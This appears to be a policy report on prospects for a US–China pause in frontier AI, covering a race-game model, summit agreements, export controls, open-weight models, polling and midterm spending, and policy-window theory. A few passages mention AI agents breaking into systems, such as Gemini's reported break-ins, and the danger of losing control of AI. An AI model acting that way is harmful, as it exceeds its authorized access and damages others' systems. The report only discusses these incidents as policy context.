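In the model, each state either races toward superintelligence or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. A state that races moves faster, but 15 percent of its wins end in catastrophe, a figure the researchers base on expert surveys.

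Suppose the states are evenly matched and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win. A state that cheats by racing while its rival pauses has an 82 percent chance of winning, made up of a 70 percent chance of a safe win and a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. Cheating therefore raises its chance of a safe win by 20 points and its chance of catastrophe by 12. Let C be how large a state considers the step down from defeat to catastrophe, relative to the step from victory to defeat. The state will keep to a mutual pause if C is at least about 1.6.

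Pausing alone is much harder to justify. If a state pauses while its rival keeps racing, its chance of a safe win falls from about 43 percent to 18 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 percent to 12 percent, because the rival's AI can still go wrong. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

Below 1.6, both states race, which the researchers call Preemption. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between those values, in the Trust world, the governments face the assurance game again, because both would prefer to pause together but either would race if it expected the other to.

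A gap between the states changes these thresholds. The table gives the value of C above which each state pauses, using the same assumptions:

| | Even race | Leader would win four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if follower pauses | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| Leader pauses even if follower races | 8.9 | 2.9 |
| Follower pauses if leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Follower pauses even if leader races | 8.9 | 14.8 |

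A clear leader is easier to persuade to pause than the follower, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The follower stands to gain the most by overtaking a leader that has paused. If the leader would win nine times in ten, it pauses alone once C passes about 1.0, but the follower keeps racing until C reaches 3.7.

The researchers call that range Subversion, and it is close to what American opponents of a slowdown fear, that the United States would hold back and China would exploit it. In this range the leader still does better by pausing, even though its chance of winning drops from 90 percent to 67, because racing would add a danger of its own. Restraint could therefore be the better choice for the United States even though China might well take advantage of it.

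The result depends on the inputs. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the prize, the two thresholds in an even race fall to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also lowers them. If the risk from racing is 2 percent instead of 15 percent, the threshold for a mutual pause rises to 3.5. So a government has little reason to pause if it thinks the danger is small or that defeat by China would be nearly as bad as extinction.

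The model's assumptions also favor pausing. In it, a pause removes all the danger, and one of the states then wins the prize safely. That is more like pacing than a ban, and it assumes that the extra time solves the safety problem. The states choose only once, so neither can resume racing if it catches the other cheating.

The researchers argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more damaging, which would favor a pause. They cite scientists' open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and it reveals little about how Beijing weighs the danger. This view is not settled in Washington either. In September, Trump dismissed concerns about AI as a "hoax", according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026).

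### Can one side win safely?

*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race is self-defeating. As *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* summarizes it, racing maximizes the danger of war between great powers and of losing control of AI, so rational states are in a trust dilemma and should restrain each other. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the other militarily, which is the reason to race, the country about to lose has a strong motive to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeds. If it would not, coming second is bearable, and there is less reason to take risks to be first.

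Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the opposite conclusion in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought the United States could get well ahead if it guarded its research secrets and built enough computing power, and that only a healthy lead would leave room to slow down for safety at the critical moment.

The table gives Aschenbrenner some support, since the leader needs far less persuading to pause when its lead is large. So does the older race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader that knows its rival's position takes more precautions the further ahead it is. But the United States leads by about half a year, and Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the leader uses that time for safety when the time comes. American companies also compete with one another, and any company that paused alone would lose its lead over the others before the national lead ran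 out. The plan therefore needs a domestic limit too. It also gives the follower no reason to accept a widening gap.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping ended a summit at the White House on 25 September with two modest agreements. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet again by November. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints each side's published wording, which gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither side's wording includes a limit on development.

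Xi said at the summit that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too. Xi's position sounds more favorable to safety rules, but it is a principle and doesn't commit any Chinese company to anything.

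The incident channel would be most useful in a case like the Hugging Face break-in if the victim were in the other country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

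Domestic reporting is the weak point, because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Google took about four months to disclose Gemini's break-ins. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in mid-November, around a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he instead announced that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as reported in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed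 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks.

Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump also said both leaders wanted regulations. In Shenzhen, however, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks can help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other. Cooperation in the assurance game depends on that confidence, but a rule about military commands doesn't test whether either country would accept slower AI development.

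### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Before the UN General Assembly in September, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea. Britain also stayed out, but its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control", according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

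Burnham went further on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI was approaching the point of improving itself without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Its four guardrails would require that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that dangerous capabilities stay out of the wrong hands.

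He had consulted Amodei and Hassabis two days before. 凤凰网's *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026) reports that Hassabis then reposted the statement, called human oversight and adaptable safety standards essential, and said he looked forward to working with governments. As in September, Hassabis supported the direction but promised nothing on Google's behalf.

The reason for urgency came from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, which is "highly uncertain" but believes capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them. The Manchester summit, where Burnham hopes leaders will sign the compact, isn't until November 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he conceded the world could not wait that long. The institute is to publish draft standards before the G20's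 December meeting in Miami, where Burnham takes over from Trump.

The compact would need American and Chinese consent. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, quotes a senior figure who describes the plan as something like a coalition of the willing, and expects Burnham to avoid substantive moves in Miami and begin private talks instead. Middle-sized countries could agree on tests without the superpowers, and perhaps require them of any model sold in their markets, but they could not slow training in California or Hangzhou. The compact's four guardrails don't include a speed limit, although its standards for human control could lead to one if developers failed to meet them.

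### Chips as a way to buy time

Amodei proposes to slow development at home and seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". These controls restrict which advanced chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China. In the earlier example, they might be what slows Chinese developers to three-quarters speed. They would give American developers time to slow down even without China's agreement.

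Three bills in Congress would tighten the controls:

| Bill | What it would do | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers track where advanced chips are and report suspected diversion | Buyers who defeat the tracking; chips already in China |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more say over chip exports; a revised text would bar Chinese customers for good from buying the top chips or renting them remotely | Smuggling |
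| MATCH Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling and servicing chipmaking equipment for China | Allies' reluctance; equipment China already owns |

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill contained all three by 11 November, although the Trump administration had not endorsed them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties have since backed adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

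Huang argues that banning all chip sales to China would backfire by pushing it to build up its own chip industry. He told House members this on 1 December, while accepting some limits for national security, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026). His written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate two days later adds that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, since it once valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion.

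Recent sales fit Huang's argument poorly. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. China's government restricted purchases of the H200, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under license. Bessent attributed the scarcity of orders to China's efforts to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. So Beijing is pursuing independence from American chips even when Washington allows sales. Huang could reply that earlier bans are the reason, and a complete ban might still make Chinese companies switch to domestic chips faster than they are now.

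The leaks are a more immediate limit on buying time. Huang told the Senate he believed that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. Chinese firms have also rented Nvidia chips in data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to train their models, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A fourth bill described there, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate this practice. The department issued an interim rule against it in mid-November. Each leak that officials close now makes Chinese progress depend more on China's own factories. Controls on equipment may hold those factories back for years, but Washington can't shut them down.

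Amodei's plan also calls for China to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to keep it behind. Controls make that cooperation harder to get by widening the gap between leader and follower. In the two-state model's table, a wider gap raises the follower's threshold for joining a pause from 1.6 to 3.1. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether an American proposal to go slowly was meant to prevent a catastrophe or to preserve the lead.

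But the same controls also let the leader rely less on trust, and they give Washington something to trade. It could offer to relax some of them in return for limits that inspectors can verify. Amodei hasn't proposed that exchange, and senators who talk of cutting off China's chips would probably oppose it. Chip tracking could also support an agreement, because inspectors need to know where the chips are. Knowing a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing, though.

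### Models that nobody can recall

Even a verified agreement between the two governments would not undo the release of open-weight models that developers had already published. People can keep copies of these models and strip out their safeguards.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Suppose the leading American developers stop at a level of capability they consider dangerous, while developers of open-weight models carry on. If the open-weight developers kept their recent pace, anyone could download a model at about that level for free four months later. The leading developers would still have avoided building anything more dangerous, but they could no longer control who used capabilities like those they had already built.

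Publishing a model also adds competitors. A company in a third country can start from the published model instead of spending years catching up, so an agreement between today's leaders has to cover developers that barely exist yet. A newcomer would still need many chips to run thousands of copies of the model as researchers, which would limit what it could do. But a small group with a modest cluster could modify a model for cyberattacks, and no agreement about large training runs would prevent that.

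Openness also has advantages for an agreement. Huang argues that open models help researchers examine AI and improve its safety. Outsiders can measure a published model themselves, whereas they learned of Anthropic's recent acceleration only because METR had access to models the company had kept private. Gan's result also suggests that openness has advantages, though publishing a model's parameters helps everyone else as well as the leading labs.

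A ban on open release would be hard to negotiate, because most of the leading Chinese companies publish their best models and the leading American ones mostly don't. The Chinese government could see it as protection for American business. A required test before publication would treat the two countries more evenly. Both would have to require it, because a dangerous model published in either country is available everywhere the same day.

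## Do voters want AI slowed, and does it change what politicians do?

President Trump opposes slowing AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage, but most Americans think the technology is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. The center interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after Amodei's essay. Sixty-four percent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said it was developing too quickly.

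It is harder to tell what people would give up for a slower pace, or whether their opinion affects how they vote.

### What happens when a question mentions China

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a CBS/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Respondents generally preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

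These answers don't necessarily conflict, because the survey let people favor both goals. In other polls, they had to choose. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported a similar result when the choice was between protecting the public and promoting innovation. A Reuters/Ipsos poll this autumn also found that a large majority preferred safety to staying ahead.

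| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| CBS/YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Views on slowing AI and on competing with China | Slow down, don't stop, but develop faster than China |
| Reuters/Ipsos, autumn 2026 | US poll | Is slowing down good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
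| Same poll | Same sample | Safety first, or staying ahead? | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| Fox, 15–18 May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public, or promote innovation? | 80% protect, 19% promote |
| Fox, 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid progress to stay ahead? | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |

So people support competing with China when they don't have to give anything up for it, but most rank it below safety. AP-NORC found the same order when it asked about each goal separately. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about 8 in 10 adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half thought the same of competing with China.

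The forced choices probably overstate support for a slowdown, though. "Careful" is an appealing word, and a voter can choose careful development while assuming the United States will stay ahead anyway. The Fox question didn't measure whether people would still prefer caution if China took the lead, which is what opponents of a slowdown worry about.

"Faster than China" is also ambiguous. If people mean that America should stay ahead, it can slow down until its lead of six or seven months runs out. If they mean that America should progress at a faster rate, it can slow down substantially only if China does too.

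That would take some kind of agreement with China, and here the wording of the question matters in the opposite direction. Fox's voters split 51 to 49 on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, with 6 in 10 Democrats favoring coordination and 6 in 10 Republicans favoring independence. But *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found large majorities of both parties in favor of an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. The program surveyed 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, and in nearly all of them two-thirds of each party supported every proposal it tested. Republicans seem to like the treaty when someone describes it to them and dislike it when the alternative is American independence. Opponents would certainly bring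 up independence in a real ratification debate.

People also want the government to act on AI, but they disagree about who should oversee it. In the University of Maryland survey, 80 percent of the national sample, including 79 percent of Republicans, favored a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. When Fox asked in December who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the tech industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. AP-NORC found that 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, though the Democrats had hardly gained from it. On AI, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democratic Party more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

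### How much AI weighs in a vote

A politician can safely ignore a large majority if none of its members will vote on the issue. Salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. AI's salience has risen quickly from a low level.

In December 2025, Navigator Research's *2025 Wrapped* (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters to pick from a list the five issues that mattered most for the president and Congress. Only 7 percent picked AI, while 57 percent picked inflation. The polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January, but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue.

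By the autumn, AI looked important or marginal depending on how pollsters asked. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports results from the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 people who voted in the November midterms. About a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports an NBC exit poll in which 23 percent called data centers a crucial factor and another 33 percent called them a major one, for a total of 56 percent.

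| Survey | What counted | AI or data centers | Cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, December 2025 | One of the five most important issues | 7% | 57% |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | High priority for the next Congress | About 40% (new AI laws) | About 80% |
| AP Voter Poll, November 2026 | Crucial factor in the vote | About 25% | Roughly half |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Crucial or major factor in the vote | 56% | About 90% in the AP Voter Poll |

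The October figures come from KSAT's *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (2026). Ending the war with Iran was a high priority for about 7 in 10 voters and also ranked well above AI laws.

Voters can call several issues a major factor, so the 56 percent doesn't mean that AI decided most people's votes. In PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), where voters could name only one top issue, about 4 in 10 chose the economy and 3 in 10 the state of democracy, leaving about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

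It is also unclear what the 56 percent had in mind. Nazzaro and Frazin describe the question as one about data centers, but the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* says the same result covers both AI and data centers. That number would include both people angry about a data center near their home and people afraid of self-improving AI, and the two groups want different laws.

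### The building down the road

Opposition to data centers rose from 42 percent in December 2025 to 63 percent in July, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). In November, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centers or related construction, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine.

Most of the reasons people give for opposing data centers have little to do with frontier safety. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes an August survey that asked 1,000 adults about data centers in their own communities. Sixty-five percent were opposed. When people explained their views in their own words, 28 percent of answers mentioned harm to the environment, 15 percent mentioned quality of life (such as noise), and 10 percent mentioned higher utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed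 a broad distrust of AI or its industry, including one respondent who wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale.

Voters also worry about jobs. CBS found that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about everything else it might do, while age and party made little difference. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers was as popular a goal as keeping AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times story, mentioned *Terminator* but said his main worry was a stream of self-driving trucks on the interstate.

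These concerns overlap. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent people's fears of being replaced by AI and paying more for energy. He has an interest in saying so, because it makes a planning dispute look like support for his cause, but his claim is consistent with CBS's finding.

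The difference matters when legislators decide what to do. A company can answer complaints about data centers by building elsewhere, using less water or paying for its own power lines, none of which slows AI development. A broad moratorium on construction might slow it, because developers would eventually run short of computing power, but a 180-day halt would not stop a model that is already helping to design its successor in an existing data center. Legislators could respond to fear of job losses with retraining programs or taxes on automation as easily as with limits on training AI models. Many voters want AI kept under human control, which comes closest to asking for coordinated restraint, but no election survey has shown how many of them would change their vote over it.

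### Two networks, both friendly to AI

Two political funding networks tried to influence how Congress would regulate AI. Both used super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Dario Amodei and other AI safety advocates; Anthropic |
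| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending and election figures come from a syndicated report in NDTV Profit, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports from official filings that Andreessen and Horowitz, who founded a venture capital firm, each gave the network $25 million. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Amodei gave Public First $1 million of his own money. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of it goes toward elections. The restriction probably makes less difference than it seems, because a gift for lobbying or research can free other money for campaigns.

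The two networks' figures add up to at least $117 million, but Stan cites a tracker that counts $79 million from AI super PACs. The tracker covers only House and Senate races, and Leading the Future also bought ads in the Florida governor's race, which may explain part of the gap. Elon Musk spent at least $445 million on the elections, far more than either total.

Public First wants stricter rules, which need not slow development, and the syndicated report calls both networks "unabashed promoters of AI". Voters who wanted a pause therefore had no large funding network on their side.

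### Why 41 out of 48 means little

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85 percent of the time, and those backed by Public First won 59 percent of the time. These rates are almost no evidence of which network had more influence, because a group can choose to back candidates who would have won anyway.

Suppose a group backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97 percent chance of winning, and 8 in even races. Even if its money has no effect, it can expect about 43 winners, or 89 percent. A group that backs 17 candidates in even races can expect 8 or 9 winners without helping any of them. Measuring influence requires comparing each candidate's result with what would have happened without the money.

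Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. Stan, citing WIRED, puts that spending at about $10 million. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated from official records that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

Money may matter more in a primary, where a party's voters choose its candidate. In a safe district the primary practically decides who goes to Congress, and turnout is usually low. In April, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that Leading the Future was backing Aaron Flint in a Montana district the article called reliably Republican. Flint won the nomination but lost in November.

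A list of winners also leaves out the candidates a group tried to defeat. Leading the Future's most prominent success was the defeat of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety. Bores lost the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him.

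The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters didn't choose an opponent of regulation. That makes Bores's defeat weaker evidence than it first appears that the industry can punish a lawmaker for regulating it. The spending may have been meant as a warning to other politicians, who might hesitate to sponsor an AI bill after seeing what happened to Bores. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told WIRED that the network's purpose was intimidation.

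If so, the victory lost the network future funding. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

South Carolina's Senate race was the network's largest bet on a competitive general election. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator, in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-leads Public First, said Graham's defeat showed "being pro-data center can't help you". But according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Andrews's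 technology agenda included protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools. Her victory shows that voters will elect a critic of the tech industry, but it doesn't show that they want a limit on frontier training.

Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee their support on policy either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulation that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, wants federal guardrails so that AI develops "carefully and transparently".

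### What else happened in November

The Democrats won both houses of Congress. The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins* reported that they had won at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and 228 of 435 House seats, with a few races still undecided. They won in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina.

Voters had many other reasons to turn against the Republicans. Consumer prices were 3.7 percent higher than a year earlier, and the war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices. Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of voters thought Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and that about 8 in 10 of those voters backed the Democratic House candidate. This means just over half of all voters both held that view and voted Democratic. More than half also called government corruption crucial to their vote. CBS News (2026),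 reporting on its own exit poll, described the election as a referendum on Trump. Corbett (2026), in *Post-Midterms Report Stresses Economic Populism Propelled Democrats to Victory*, cites surveys by the progressive firm Data for Progress in which 41 percent of swing voters put the economy, jobs and the cost of living first.

AI may still have contributed. In the August survey published by Talking Points Memo, people who opposed data centers were more likely to plan on voting Democratic, even after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. But the researchers don't list anger about prices or Trump among their controls, and either could lead someone to both oppose data centers and vote Democratic. CBS also found that most Republican voters opposed a data center in their area and still voted Republican.

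Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had predicted that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew, he announced that it would stop issuing new data center permits. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said the pause existed "in name only". The advocacy group Public Citizen had found that the state was still issuing some permits, which led Texas to shut down its automatic system. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, also changed his position on data centers and lost his Senate race. Voters may not have believed either man, but if AI had been the main reason for the Republicans' losses, changing position should have protected them more than it did.

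### A mandate for what?

Democrats quickly claimed a mandate. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, called the result an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake in American politics, and said the new majority must protect people's jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Senator Ed Markey promised tech executives many subpoenas. These are threats to investigate and regulate the industry, but neither is a position on how fast AI should improve.

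Republicans disagree. Trump said that his party's voters "didn't like the candidates". An anonymous Republican strategist who works with tech companies told Miller and colleagues that the data center issue reflected a broader failure to explain how the party's policies would help ordinary people, which suggests that the party needs a better message rather than a new policy. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for tech companies, thought that AI had hurt the party, and that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" in places where it needed to. Her view fits the polls in which people ranked staying ahead of China below safety, though her clients would presumably have preferred a different one.

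Carson called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That fairly describes how poorly the industry's money did in competitive races, but his own network's Republicans mostly lost too. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, didn't dispute that voters want regulation. He said any AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate, so its supporters should build a broad coalition.

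The election seems to have made it riskier for politicians to oppose all AI regulation. Abbott and Paxton changed their positions before the vote, Donalds broke with his donors, and the best-funded AI network mostly avoided close races. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI spending.

There is much less evidence of a mandate for binding limits on the pace of frontier AI. The ballot measures concerned construction, and candidates who ran against tech companies talked about data centers, electricity bills and children. Some also raised the larger danger, including Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who said in his victory speech that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. But even the winners with the clearest interest in AI policy have mostly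 proposed other measures. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, one of Public First's main beneficiaries, promised rules for chatbots and federal standards for transparency and accountability. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First also backed, has a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks.

Judging by the polls, pacing AI development would be popular if a politician proposed it, though a campaign about China or lost jobs could reduce that support. A member of Congress could address most of the complaints voters made this year by voting for cheaper electricity, child safety rules and more disclosure, without slowing any training runs. Supporters of a binding limit would have to persuade members to go further, and would need at least some Republican votes in the Senate. Opponents have an easier job because they only have to block or weaken a bill in one chamber, or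 persuade Trump to veto it.

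## When do openings for regulation appear, and why do they close?

A popular proposal can stall in Congress for years and then pass within weeks. The American drug law of 1962 did so after newspapers reported that a sedative had deformed thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Political scientists have studied why such openings appear and why most of them close without producing a law. Their explanations fit the history of AI laws fairly well, though AI complicates them because, unlike a sedative, it becomes more powerful while legislators debate it.

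### Three things that must coincide

John Kingdon published the best-known account of these openings in 1984, after studying how issues gained and lost attention in the US federal government. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), he described three separate streams rather than a single process in which a government notices a problem, studies the possible solutions and picks the best one. In the problem stream, an event draws officials' attention to something they had ignored. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff and interest groups develop proposals, often for years and often with a different problem in mind. In the politics stream, elections, lobbying and the national mood make politicians more or less willing to act. A policy window is the short time when the three streams come together and a law can pass.

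Attention shifts faster than people can draft a proposal, so someone has to write it before the problem becomes urgent. While they wait for an opening, supporters revise the proposal in a process Kingdon called "softening". They cut costs and drop provisions until officials find it workable and politicians can accept it.

Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows* summarizes several reasons for this closing from Kingdon's work. The problem may seem fixed, the crisis may pass, or an important official may leave. People may also decide that nothing will happen, or fail to unite behind one proposal.

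Kingdon's account is easier to fit to past events than to use for prediction. If a bill fails, someone can always say that a stream was missing. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied the account between 2000 and 2014, but they ask whether researchers can measure the causes in such a flexible metaphor. The account works better as a checklist before a crisis, covering questions such as whether a finished proposal exists and whether anyone with enough votes wants it.

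### A drug bill that was already waiting

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959. He was worried about high prices and misleading advertising, but his original bill did not win enough support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*. Meanwhile, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad prescribed for morning sickness, because the manufacturer's safety evidence was inadequate.

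In July 1962, news reports described her refusal and the thousands of children abroad born with missing or shortened limbs. The manufacturer had already sent the drug to 1,200 American doctors, and FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* links it to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States. Kefauver reintroduced his bill with safety provisions that the FDA had drafted. Both houses passed it unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later, less than three months after the news broke.

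Under the old law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. The new law required the FDA to approve the drug first and the manufacturer to prove that it worked. It left out most of Kefauver's provisions on price competition. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which was dangerous but did work as a sedative. The disaster gave legislators a reason to pass a proposal that was largely about other problems.

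Britain had hundreds of thalidomide births, more than the United States, but no bill as far along. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* describes only a quiet debate among officials when the disaster became public. In 1964 a committee began to review new drugs with the industry's voluntary cooperation, which may have made a law seem less urgent. Parliament did not pass the Medicines Act until 1968, and it took effect in 1971, about nine years after the American law.

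### Why some disasters change the law

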